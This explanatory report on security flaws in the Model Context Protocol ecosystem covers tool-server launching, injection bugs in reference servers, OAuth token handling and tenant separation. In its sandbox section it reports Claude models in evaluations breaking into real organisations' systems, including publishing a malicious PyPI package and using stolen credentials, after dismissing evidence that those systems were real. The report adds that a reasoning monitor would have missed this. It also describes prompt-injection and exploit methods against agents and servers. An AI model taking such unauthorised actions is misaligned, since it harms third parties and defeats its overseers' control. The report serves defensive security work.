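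Anthropic's position is weaker where it uses the word "secure", because an SDK that runs any command it receives, without warning the developer, is safe only if the developer already knows the risk. The NSA guidance of May 2026 recommends both more careful implementation by developers and clearer specifications for the protocol. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so it is no longer the only party involved.

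### What an allowlist or a manifest would prevent

OX Security proposed several changes to the SDKs, including an allowlist of commands. Flowise and Upsonic had already tried a version of this. Flowise permitted only five programs, including Python, Docker and a launcher for JavaScript packages, and also filtered their arguments. But these programs are made to run other code. The package launcher, for instance, can download and run a stranger's package. Obsidian stresses that this took no clever trick, because Flowise had built the feature to do this.

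Flowise responded by blocking more options. Its developers wanted to "limit what we know is bad" without removing a feature that people used. The public record lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.1.0, but Obsidian still got past the checks in 3.1.2. Obsidian advises operators who don't need local servers to turn them off, as Flowise's cloud service already does. Upsonic kept its allowlist and added a warning, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-30625 Detail* (2026).

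LiteLLM's fix also includes an allowlist of seven similar launchers. It now restricts the preview functions to administrators, which is probably more useful. Administrators can still run any program this way, but they usually have that power anyway. LangBot, a chatbot platform, had no such restriction in version 4.10.7 and earlier, so any logged-in user could change the launch command, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-54449 Detail*.

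A list of complete commands, each with its exact package and version, would be much stronger than a list of program names. Another of OX Security's suggestions is similar. The developer sets up the permitted servers in advance, and users choose from a menu. An outsider with access to Langflow's form could then start only servers the developer had approved. But users could no longer add their own servers, which is a large part of what MCP offers them. Each developer would also have to write their own list, because Anthropic could not write one that suits every application.

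OX Security also suggested that the SDK run arbitrary commands only after developers turned on a setting. This might have helped teams that had not noticed the risk, but it would have broken existing applications until someone updated them, and it would have blocked nothing once the setting was on. It would have done little for Flowise, whose developers knew about the danger and had tried to contain it.

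Another proposal is for the SDK to launch only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares a server's program and settings. How much this would help depends on who can write the manifest. If a coding agent can edit it, a hostile web page may be able to influence it through the agent, as it could with the old configuration file. A digital signature from a trusted publisher would prevent such edits but would not prove that the publisher's program is harmless.

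### Coding agents and developer tools

Coding agents make this problem more awkward because they can write files, including their own MCP configuration. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026), hostile web content could make Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, add a local server to its configuration and start it without further action by the user. OX Security calls this "zero-click", which is a little strong, since in its own technical account the attack begins when the victim copies a prompt from the attacker's website.

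The other editors that OX Security tested asked the user at least once before changing the file. The researchers object that people may approve the change without knowing what it contains. Obsidian gives the approval more weight, comparing it to marking a project as trusted in Claude Code, which already lets the project's files run commands. A prompt that displays the full command would partly address both concerns, but only for users who can tell what the command does.

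Researchers reported a more lasting version of the problem in October 2026. They found that an instruction file, a text file that tells a coding agent how to work on a project, could make an agent permanently register a hostile server in its own configuration. The danger then continues after the conversation ends, even if the user deletes the instruction file.

Tools for MCP developers have had related flaws. MCP Inspector uses a helper process to launch the tool server a developer wants to test. This helper did not authenticate the requests it received, so someone other than the developer could send it a command to launch (CVE-2025-49596). OX Security counts this flaw among the earlier cases of the same problem.

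CVE-2025-6514 affected mcp-remote, a small program that lets a host designed for local servers use a remote one. The host starts mcp-remote on the user's machine, and mcp-remote passes messages between the host and the remote server. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page. Before version 0.1.16, mcp-remote handed that address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a hostile server could run commands on the user's machine. An allowlist of commands would have let mcp-remote start, because the command in the user's configuration was the genuine one.

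### What a sandbox can contain

Checks on the entry can fail, so the remaining defence is to limit what the launched program can do. A sandbox, often a container or a virtual machine, gives a program access only to chosen files and network addresses. The orders server needs its own program files and a connection to the order database. If its sandbox allows only those, a hostile program that replaced it could not read the support worker's documents or send data to an outside address.

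It could still do anything the real orders server is allowed to do, such as read customers' orders with the server's database password. It could also return false or manipulative text to the model, which might then send the orders out through the email server. Some companies rejected OX Security's reports because their products run code in sandboxes. The researchers accepted that sandboxes protect other users' data, but noted that an attacker could still misuse the machine to mine cryptocurrency or route traffic.

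Flowise often runs in a container, but the commands it launches run in that same container, often with full administrative rights, and can read every credential Flowise has stored. Obsidian therefore recommends a separate, tightly restricted sandbox for each tool server.

A sandbox also has to be closed in practice, and in 2026 Anthropic found that some of its own were not. These sandboxes were used for cybersecurity tests, not tool servers. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet without either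 company noticing.

Four models gained access to real organisations' systems over seven test runs. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations then known to be affected when it published its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

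In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been misinformed about where they were. In September, after a closer study, it revised that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

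Both explanations are reasons not to rely on a written boundary. The sentence about internet access blocked no connections, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. It also weakened monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network block would have worked whatever the model or the monitor concluded, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

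Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it for unauthorised actions. Because the access was intentional, isolation would not have been the remedy.

Anthropic says it could have discovered the open connection in its own tests sooner by checking every route to the internet before a test began or by watching the logs while it ran. The shop could do the pre-test check by trying to reach an outside address from inside the orders server's sandbox before the agent receives any customer's ticket.

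## Tool arguments that reach shells, files, databases and internal networks

Suppose the orders server is genuine, runs in a working sandbox, and receives a correctly formatted `find_order` request from the support worker's own agent. The model chose the order number in that request and may have copied it from a customer's ticket, though a developer could easily treat it as something the support worker typed. The number could be wrong because hostile text manipulated the model or because the model made an ordinary mistake, and the server can't detect either from the request.

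### A valid format is not a safe value

A schema check tests whether an argument matches its declared form, for example whether `order_id` is text, while a safety check tests whether the server may use that particular text for the operation it is about to perform.

A strict schema can block some unsafe arguments. If the shop's order numbers always have four to eight digits, the schema can require that format, which keeps database instructions out of the field. Most arguments are harder to restrict. The body of an email can contain any punctuation. A file path or web address can be well formed and still point to something the server should not access, and where it points can depend on the state of the disk or network at that moment.

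Unchecked tool arguments lead to four well-known classes of flaw. Command injection and SQL injection occur when part of an argument is run as an instruction. Server-side request forgery and path traversal occur when an argument points to a network address or file that should be off limits. The reference servers that Anthropic published as examples for other developers have had all four flaws or very similar ones.

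### Command injection

Many tool servers are thin wrappers around a command-line program. A wrapper is risky if it joins the program's name and the model's arguments into a single line and passes that line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells give some punctuation a special meaning, so a file name containing such punctuation can end the intended command and begin another. Whoever influenced the file name can then run programs with the server's privileges. The standard fix is to start the program directly and pass each argument as a separate item, so that no shell interprets it.

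This fix has a gap, because the program itself may interpret its arguments. The reference Git server lets an agent work with repositories, project folders whose history Git records. Its tool for comparing versions of files passed the name of the requested version to Git unchecked, and Git treated any value that looked like an option as one. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, one such option writes the comparison to a file of the caller's choice. The comparison was usually empty, so writing it erased the file's contents.

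This flaw, called argument injection, is CVE-2025-68144. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates its severity as medium (6.3) and reports the same weakness in the tool for switching versions. The maintainers now reject values that begin with a hyphen and confirm that the value names a real version before running Git. The second check is stronger because it works as an allowlist.

### SQL injection

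The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the statement with placeholders and the database receives the values separately. This suits `find_order` well because its statement never changes. LangGraph's checkpoint search used parameters for values but not for field names.

The security company Trend Micro found that the reference SQLite server, which connects agents to a small database, inserted unchecked input into SQL statements. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* illustrates the danger with a support agent much like the shop's. A customer submits a ticket whose text ends the intended SQL statement and adds a second ticket, already marked "open". The system screens only "pending" tickets for hostile instructions, so it misses the second one. When the agent later reads that ticket, it follows the instructions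 inside and, because it has permission to send email, emails customer data to the attacker.

Trend Micro recommends using placeholders and allowing only one SQL statement per request, but its sample fix still accepts the statement from the model. Placeholders then help only if the model puts the customer's words among the values, and a single statement can still delete a table. A tool built to run model-written SQL can't fully separate instructions from data, because its argument is an instruction. The remaining protection is to limit the database account's permissions, for example to read-only access to two tables.

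The maintainers described the reference PostgreSQL server as read-only, but Datadog Security Labs' *Mcp Vulnerability Case Study* (2025) reports an SQL injection that bypassed this restriction and ran arbitrary statements. Permissions set in the database itself are more reliable because they apply to every statement, however the server assembled it.

### Server-side request forgery

If the shop added a tool that opens links in tickets, the tool's server would request each page itself. The server could reach the shop's internal websites or other programs on its own machine, which customers can't reach directly. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack in which an outsider gets a server to fetch such an address.

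On cloud machines, the most valuable target is often the metadata service, an internal address where programs get their cloud credentials. The security company Bishop Fox describes this risk in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, whose tool for converting documents to Markdown accepted any address. On an Amazon cloud machine, an attacker could have used the tool to retrieve the machine's credentials. The damage would have depended on what those credentials allowed.

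The usual fix is to look up the link's IP address, refuse the request if the address is internal, and repeat the check after every redirect. A server that needs only a few websites can use an allowlist.

The reference Fetch server, which retrieves web pages for agents, did not at first block requests to internal addresses. The Model Context Protocol package page for release 2025.4.7 describes no such protection. Hungerford (2025), a project member, proposed it in August 2025 in *Add host allowlisting and IP blocking to Fetch server*. According to the newer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Fetch MCP Server*, the server refuses internal addresses by default and checks every redirect. Operators who need intranet pages can turn this protection off, and older copies may lack it.

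The maintainers also document gaps in the guard. It looks up a website's address before each request, but the name may point to a different address by the time the server connects, a trick called DNS rebinding. Hungerford's proposal aimed to close this gap by checking the address when the server connects. The guard also can't check names that only a proxy, an intermediary server, can look up.

Other developers' guards have failed because the same numeric address can be written in several ways. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail*, version 3.0.1 of auth-fetch-mcp, a community server, did not recognise the machine's own address when it was written in a newer notation. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026), the guard in mcp-fetch, another community server, did not remove the brackets that surround some addresses, so it treated such an address as an unknown name and let it through.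 The connecting code then removed the brackets and connected. In both cases the guard and the connecting code parsed the same text differently. A firewall is a good second barrier because it checks only the address the server actually contacts.

### Path traversal

A check on file access can fail in the same way. In path traversal, a file path leads outside the server's permitted folder, so the agent can read or change files the operator never offered it. The server should find the file's real location, compare whole folder names in that location with the permitted folder, and refuse access if either step fails.

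The reference Filesystem server, which lets an agent read and write files in folders the operator has listed, failed at two of these steps. *EscapeRoute*, written by Beber for the security company Cymulate, describes both flaws.

The first, CVE-2025-53110, arose because the server checked only that the requested path began with the text of a permitted one. If the shop permitted `/shop/orders`, a request for `/shop/orders_private` would pass, although that folder is not inside the permitted one. Beber gives the flaw a score of 7.3.

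The second, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links, which are entries on a disk that point to a file elsewhere. The server checked where a link led and raised an error if the destination was off limits. But the error-handling code treated this error as a sign that the file did not exist yet, as when an agent saves a new document. It then checked the folder containing the link and, because that folder was allowed, approved the request.

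Through such a link, an attacker could read or change any file that the server's account could. Beber used one to write a file that macOS reads at login, so that macOS opened the calculator at the next login. An attacker could use the same method to start a harmful program. Someone first has to place the link, and in Beber's demonstration a low-privileged user of the same computer did so. The flaw is therefore more serious on a shared machine than on a personal laptop.

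During the test, Claude's output flagged that it had entered a folder missing from its list and that this might be a "security vulnerability", but the server had already granted the access, so the warning came too late to prevent it.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July.

The Git server had simpler flaws. Operators could start it with a setting meant to confine it to one repository, but the server never checked requests against that setting. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) scores this flaw at 6.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records that the tool for creating repositories also accepted any folder. Together, the two flaws allowed an agent to turn a folder of private keys into a repository and read the keys. Cyata notes that this puts the keys in the model's context but does not by itself send them to an attacker.

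The December 2025 fix checked which repository a request named, but not the list of files that an agent can ask Git to stage for the next commit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes how that list could include files outside the repository, which a later push might then have sent elsewhere. Because one request can carry several paths, each path needs its own check.

### How the Git and Filesystem servers combined

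Cyata's researchers also found a way to run code, although neither server had a tool for it. The Git server could create a repository in any folder but could not write arbitrary text files. The Filesystem server could write text files but could not make them executable, which ruled out the researchers' first idea.

They then found a Git feature that removed this obstacle. A repository's configuration file can name commands for Git to run when it processes certain files. The Filesystem server could write that configuration as ordinary text, and the Git server could later make Git process a matching file. Git then ran the command as if the repository's owner had configured it.

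The CVE records cover the Git flaws separately, and their medium scores don't reflect the effect of combining them, so the evidence for the combination comes only from Cyata. Cyata's claim that the flaws work on any configuration is more accurate for reading and overwriting files than for code execution, which required a second tool that could write files. Many code editors had such a tool built in, although Cyata says some of these routes are now more restricted.

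The combination seems to have changed Anthropic's response. Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic closed the report as informative a day later. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report covering argument injection and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it in September. The report it first closed had included two of the three flaws that later received CVE numbers.

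The maintainers removed the tool that creates repositories because the server is meant for existing ones. Cyata still advises operators to review which servers run together. A developer testing the Filesystem server alone would have little reason to think about Git's configuration, so whoever assembles the agent has to do this review. A sensible rule is to deny file-writing tools access to any folder where another program looks for instructions.

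### Which versions have the fixes

The CVE records for two of the Git flaws listed version 2025.12.17 as the fix before that version was released. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* and Cyata both list 2025.12.18. An operator who stopped at 2025.12.18 still has the flaw from 2026. The two Filesystem advisories, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), differ slightly on the older version numbers but agree on 2025.7.1 as the fix.

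| Reference server | Flaw | Affected versions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | SQL injection | Archived versions and earlier copies | Archived in May 2025, no patch planned |
| PostgreSQL | SQL injection past the read-only limit | 0.6.2 | Archived in July 2025, fixed in Zed Industries' copy, version 0.1.4 |
| Filesystem | CVE-2025-53110, neighbouring folders | Before 0.6.3 or 2025.7.1 | Fixed |
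| Filesystem | CVE-2025-53109, symbolic links | Before 0.6.4 or 2025.7.1 | Fixed |
| Git | CVE-2025-68143, repositories in any folder | Before 2025.9.25 | Tool removed |
| Git | CVE-2025-68144, argument injection | Before 2025.12.18 | Fixed |
| Git | CVE-2025-68145, repository setting ignored | Before 2025.12.18 | Fixed |
| Git | CVE-2026-27735, files outside the repository | Before 2026.1.14 | Fixed |

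### Whether example code should meet production standards

When Trend Micro reported the SQLite flaw in June 2025, Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and that the flaw was "out of scope". The maintainers take a similar view of the servers they still keep, warning in the collection's Model Context Protocol README that these are educational examples and that developers should add safeguards to suit their own use.

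The reference servers' security policy seems to have become stricter about vulnerability reports, though the surviving copies are undated and their order is a guess. Anthropic's *Security Policy*, which looks like the earliest version, thanks researchers for reporting flaws and describes security as a top priority. A second version, in Anthropic's *git MCP server*, rules out bug bounties for the reference servers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes the whole repository from vulnerability reporting and accepts reports only about the SDKs.

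There is a reasonable case for this. The README lists 20 servers, many of them for other companies' products, and a small group can't maintain them all to a commercial standard. The group has archived 13 and kept seven, including Git, Filesystem and Fetch. Trend Micro's article wrongly states that all 20 have been archived. Short code is also easier to learn from, and the right safeguards depend on where a server runs.

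Critics reply that developers copy the examples anyway. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the Git server is "the one developers are expected to copy", and takes its flaws as a sign that the whole MCP ecosystem needs closer scrutiny. Trend Micro accepts that the SQLite server carried a clear warning, but points to more than 5,000 copies made before it was archived. That number is a poor measure of how many people run the SQLite server, because each copy was of the whole GitHub repository, which held many other servers.

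According to Datadog, the PostgreSQL server's package still had 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025, after the server had been withdrawn. Automated builds probably account for some of these downloads. The maintainers had a fix in their code but had not released it, so anyone installing the package got the flawed version.

Cyata, Trend Micro, Cymulate and Datadog all sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. But the maintainers weaken their own case in the README, where they promise "secure, controlled access" to tools and data, describe the Filesystem server as offering "Secure file operations with configurable access controls", and give commands for installing the servers directly. Someone who follows those commands is using the software, and may never read the code to learn from it.

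The reporting policy is hard to defend for the servers that are still maintained. It provides no private way to report a flaw in the Git server, even though private reports led to fixes for three such flaws.

Reference servers can't be expected to meet full production standards, but it is fair to expect any control they offer to work. A server can omit logins or usage limits without misleading anyone. The Git server's repository setting was misleading because operators who used it had reason to believe that other repositories were out of reach, and developers who copied the code would have copied a restriction that did nothing. Maintainers can state a control's limits, as they now do for the Fetch server's guard.

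## Whose authority a tool call carries

An order number can be safe to put in a database query and still refer to someone else's order. Which orders the server should return depends on who is asking, which can't be determined from the order number.

Deciding whose authority a tool call carries takes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, usually from a password or token. Authorization determines what that caller may do. A service can confirm that a request came from the shop's support agent yet have no rule about which orders the agent may read.

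### What a service can learn from a credential

The service that stores the orders has to authorize each call based on the credential sent with it. The support agent could use the support worker's token, its own token, or an administrator key that several of the shop's programs share.

| Credential | Caller the service can identify | Calls it can refuse | What a manipulated agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
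| Support worker's token | That worker, acting through an application | Anything the worker may not do | Whatever the token lets that worker do |
| Agent's own token | The agent, but not the worker using it | Anything outside the agent's role | Everything in the agent's role, whichever worker is using it |
| Shared administrator key | "An administrator", who could be any person or program with the key | Almost nothing | Every order, and probably the power to change or delete them |

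Under the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, an agent that uses an online service for a person should carry a token that identifies that person. An agent that checks whether a store has an item in stock can use its own token, because nobody's personal rights are involved.

The shared key has no comparable justification, but it is the easiest to set up. A local server takes its credentials from its environment, so a developer in a hurry can paste in any key that works. If the key leaks, the shop has to replace it in every program at once.

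For order lookups, the worker's token is usually the best choice. It still leaves a gap, because the model reads the customer's ticket while acting on the worker's authority, even though the customer never logs in to the agent. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration of this against the tool server of Atlassian, which makes support-desk software. An outsider filed a malicious ticket, and when an employee used an AI feature on it, the AI followed the ticket's hidden instructions with the employee's privileges. A demonstration with GitHub's tool server exploited a similar gap.

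The attacker in the Atlassian case did not need to steal or forge a token, so a stricter login would not have helped. The shop could reduce the risk by limiting each lookup to the customer on the current ticket. The host, not the model, would supply the customer's account number from the ticket system, and the orders server would return only that customer's orders.

### How OAuth issues a token

MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without handing over a password. The application receives an access token instead. Anyone who holds the token can usually use it, so it should expire quickly.

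Three programs take part. The MCP client asks for access, the tool server offers the tools, and an authorization server logs the person in and issues the token. For the shop's remote email server, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The email server refuses it and points the client to a file that names its authorization server.
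2. The client looks up the authorization server's details and identifies itself with a client ID.
3. The client generates a one-time secret and opens the authorization server's page in a browser, sending a scrambled version of the secret. It also names the email server as the service it wants to use.
4. The support worker logs in and approves the access.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
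6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, which it then includes in every request to the email server.

The one-time secret, part of a technique known as PKCE, means that someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it for a token.

Each token has scopes, which are the kinds of access it allows. The email server might have one scope for reading messages and another for sending them. Clients should ask only for the scopes they need. If a later call needs another scope, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can ask the worker to approve it. However, scopes are coarse, so a scope for reading orders doesn't specify whose orders the client can read.

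The login procedure also creates some risk, because the client follows web addresses that the tool server supplies. According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, a malicious server could use these addresses to make a client running in a company's data centre contact internal systems, which is another form of server-side request forgery. In the mcp-remote flaw, the client also received the hostile login address during this procedure.

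### Binding a token to one service

Suppose the shop's ticket and email servers rely on the same authorization server. If a token for one also worked at the other, the ticket server's operator could read the shop's email with the token that the shop's client sent.

OAuth addresses this by giving each token an audience, the service it is meant for. The client names the tool server when it requests the token, the authorization server records that name in the token, and the tool server rejects any token that names a different audience. The Model Context Protocol introduced the client's step in June 2025 to stop malicious servers from obtaining usable tokens (*Key Changes*, 2025).

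Binding a token to a tool server depends on the client, the authorization server and the tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that the binding works only if the authorization server supports it. Whether or not it does, clients must name the tool server, and the tool server must verify somehow that a token was meant for it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that developers still widely omit both steps.

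### Token passthrough

A tool server often has to call another service. The ticket server, for example, might fetch tickets from the ticket company's main programming interface (API). In token passthrough, the tool server accepts whatever token the client sends and forwards it to that API.

MCP forbids this shortcut, and its guidance explains why in some detail. The shortcut is tempting because the API can see which worker is behind the request, and the tool server's developer doesn't have to obtain or store a second credential.

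A tool server that forwards tokens to an API without checking them accepts tokens that were never meant for it. Someone with a stolen API token could then use the tool server to extract data. The API may wrongly treat the request as already checked. Usage limits and monitoring that depend on the token's audience may stop working, and the API's logs can attribute the request to the wrong caller.

Under the permitted method, the tool server acts as an OAuth client itself and obtains a separate token for the API. The ticket server then holds two kinds of token, one that lets the shop's client call the server and another that lets the server call the API. This keeps the two permissions apart, but the tool server has to manage logins at another service for all its users.

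### How a proxy can reuse an earlier consent

Managing those logins can create a confused deputy when the tool server is a proxy that connects many MCP clients to one outside service. The outside service treats the proxy as a single application with one client ID, whichever MCP client is using it.

Suppose the support worker connects to the outside service through such a proxy and approves the access. The service stores a cookie in the worker's browser so that the worker doesn't have to approve access again. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and gets the worker to click a link that starts a login for that client.

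The outside service receives the proxy's usual ID along with the worker's cookie, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then completes the login and sends its authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can act as the worker on the outside service.

The worker had agreed to let the proxy in, but never to let in this particular client. The attack needs all of the following conditions, so removing any one of them stops it:

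- the proxy uses one fixed ID at the outside service
- anyone can register a client with the proxy
- the outside service remembers consent in a cookie
- the proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client

MCP's guidance focuses on the last condition, which the proxy's developer controls. Before contacting the outside service, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. It must also record which clients each user has approved. If the proxy sets the cookie that tracks a login before the user approves, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

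Since July 2026, MCP has been phasing out the automatic registration that the attack relies on. Its replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, a file that describes a client. The file's web address serves as the client's ID. This makes it harder to invent a client, but it doesn't stop impersonation on the user's machine. A malicious program there can present the address of a genuine client's file and collect the code at a local address, while the consent page shows the genuine client's name.

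### The rules from 2024 to 2026

The first MCP specification, released in November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol and let clients and servers agree on their own methods.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core specification |
| March 2025 | Added optional rules based on OAuth 2.1; a tool server could issue tokens itself |
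| June 2025 | Gave the issuing of tokens to an authorization server; required clients to name the server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Recommended Client ID Metadata Documents; added a way to request scopes in stages |
| July 2026 | Required clients to check which authorization server replied, if the reply names one; deprecated automatic registration |

The March 2025 version of the MCP authorization rules required a lot of work from people who only wanted to publish a tool. A server could issue its own tokens directly, or it could log users in through an outside service and then issue a token of its own. The second arrangement is the kind of proxy that can become a confused deputy. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the rules, wrote that the June revision no longer required MCP servers to issue access tokens or handle user logins.

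The March 2025 rules recommended automatic registration. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made it optional in November, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated it, with at least twelve months before removal.

The July 2026 check on the authorization server's identity addresses a mix-up attack. A client deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one may trick the client into sending the attacker a code that an honest server issued. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the secret along with the code. Under the new rule, the client records which authorization server it chose and compares that with the name in the reply. The check can't protect users of an honest server that leaves its name out. Servers are only encouraged to include their names, although the maintainers expect to make this compulsory.

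Authorization is still optional in MCP. A remote server that supports it is only advised to follow MCP's authorization rules, and a local server is advised to read its credentials from the environment instead of following them. A server can therefore conform to the specification without requiring a login, and many servers on the public internet don't require one.

Clients that adopt the rules must use PKCE, name the server each token is for, and send the token with every request but never in a web address. Tool servers that adopt the rules must check that each token was issued for them, and must not accept or forward any others. Short-lived tokens and narrow scopes are recommendations. Automatic registration is still allowed for older systems.

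### The argument over the July 2026 revision

Critics of the July revision argue that it moves security work to developers and makes credentials easier to steal. Kale (2026) draws on experience building agents for companies to make this case in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. The argument depends on what replaced MCP's sessions.

Under the old design, a session ID travelled in an HTTP header that the model never read. Its replacements, called handles, are identifiers such as basket numbers that pass through the model. Pik (2026) points out in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* that a handle in the conversation can end up in a support ticket, a chat message or a shared transcript. Hostile text could also replace one handle with another. Kale concludes that a handle someone reads or plants in this way is a valid credential.

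Handles are more exposed than session IDs were, but a handle works as a credential only if the server treats it as one. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from doing that and recommends that they tie each handle to the user named in the verified token. If the shop's customers had accounts with a basket server that did this, a thief who copied a basket number could not use it, because the thief's own token would name a different user. A planted handle would fail for the same reason.

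Kale's warning applies most strongly where servers don't tie handles to users. Doing so is only a recommendation, so a server might confirm that a caller is a customer and then let that customer open anyone's basket. A server without authorization has no verified user to tie a handle to, so its handles work like passwords.

The claim that the duty has moved is weaker, since developers already had much of it. PolicyLayer reports that the November 2025 guidance recommended tying session IDs to users in the same way. According to the abstract of a talk at an OWASP (2026) application security conference, most MCP development kits provide only basic session checks and leave the critical decisions to developers. Pik's comparison makes the old design look better than it was by showing its session IDs as already bound to a user.

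The maintainers have spared developers some of this work. A server can now pause a call to ask the user a question, giving the client a record of the unfinished work to send back with the answer. Pik warns that an attacker could alter this record, for example to change the amount or recipient of a payment. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the specification requires servers to treat the returned record as attacker-controlled. The official Python kit, documented in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, seals each record before sending it and verifies it on return. Basket numbers and other handles are ordinary arguments, so developers still have to write that check for them.

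Another new risk is that credentials can leak through HTTP headers. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the network-security company Akamai, describes an option that copies chosen tool arguments into these headers so that intermediaries can route requests faster. If a developer chooses an argument that contains a password or key, every proxy and logging system along the way can read it.

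MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server display interactive panels inside the host. An attacker who got a malicious script into a panel could show the user a fake login form. The host has to run the panel in a sandbox, which makes it harder for the script to take over the host. The sandbox doesn't stop the user from typing a password into the fake form.

Both analyses came out before the final specification, so they describe possible attacks. Their conclusions also suit their publishers. Akamai sells protection for network traffic. Pik's employer, Backslash, argues that network tools can't detect these threats, and it sells software that monitors users' machines.

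Tabata (2026) takes a calmer view in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, arguing that none of the revision's six changes to authorization introduced a fundamentally new idea. The changes spell out how established OAuth practice applies when one client deals with many servers and many authorization servers. Kale lists audience-bound tokens among the July 2026 changes, but they date from June 2025.

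The July revision improved the login rules but made one old mistake easier to exploit. Developers who never checked who owned a session still have that gap, and now the model, and anyone who can influence it, can read the identifier.

### Asana's cross-customer exposure

A failure to keep customers' data separate had already exposed data a year before the revision. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI applications could search and summarise a company's work. On 4 June it found a flaw that could show one company's data to users at another. BeyondMachines reports that the exposure had lasted more than a month.

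No outsider had broken in. According to Nudge Security, the flaw could reveal task details, project information, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers. That figure counts organisations and doesn't show how many people saw another company's data. The user's own permissions still limited the kinds of information that could appear, so someone who could read comments at their own company might see comments from another.

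Asana took the server offline on 5 June and restored it on 17 June after fixing the code, according to Particle.news' *Asana Restores AI Integration Server After Customer Data Leak*. Asana asked customers, in a notice quoted by UpGuard, to delete any data that wasn't theirs. It also made them reconnect to the server manually, so that each company could decide when to resume.

This was a failure of tenant separation. A tenant is one customer of a shared service, which has to keep each tenant's data separate even when it is all in the same database. SANS NewsBites, a security newsletter, attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* attributes it more specifically to the server reusing saved answers without rechecking which organisation was asking. This is an outside company's reconstruction, not Asana's own account, though it would fit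 the symptoms.

OAuth would not have prevented this flaw. A user could log in properly and present a token with the right audience and scopes, and the server could still return another company's files. The server has to identify the tenant from the verified token and filter every query by that tenant. If it caches answers, it has to store the tenant with each one. A second filter in the database would catch a query whose author forgot the first.

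### Checks in each server or at a central gateway

A company with dozens of tool servers can't count on every developer to get this right. In three tool servers for databases, Akamai found SQL injection, missing authentication, and data that anyone could read without logging in. One of the flaws scored 10.0, the highest possible severity score.

The alternative is a gateway, a server that sits between the clients and all the tool servers. It can require a login even if a tool server doesn't, apply one set of rules about who may use which tool, and cut off a compromised account in one place. The company has to block every other path to the tool servers, or callers could bypass the gateway. MCP now has an extension for a related kind of central control, in which the company's existing login system (its identity provider) manages access to tool servers.

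Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker could fool a gateway that relies on the tool name in the HTTP header added by the July revision. The attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body, so that the gateway approves the first and the server runs the second. The specification defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to compare the two names before it can return that error. A gateway that reads the whole request can compare them itself, but doing so makes it somewhat slower.

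A network gateway can't inspect messages between a host and a local server, as Pik notes, because they stay inside one machine. It can find a handle for a remote server, contrary to Pik, if it reads the body of the request. The harder problem is that a gateway generally has no record of who owns order 4471. It can restrict `find_order` to support staff, but only the orders server or its database can check whether the order belongs to the customer in the ticket.

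When all the checks run in one gateway, an outage leaves all agents without tools, and a mistaken rule affects every agent. The gateway also holds a separate credential for each service behind it, because it is not allowed to forward the worker's token. Anyone who breaks in may be able to use all of these credentials, which made the flaw in LiteLLM's gateway especially dangerous.

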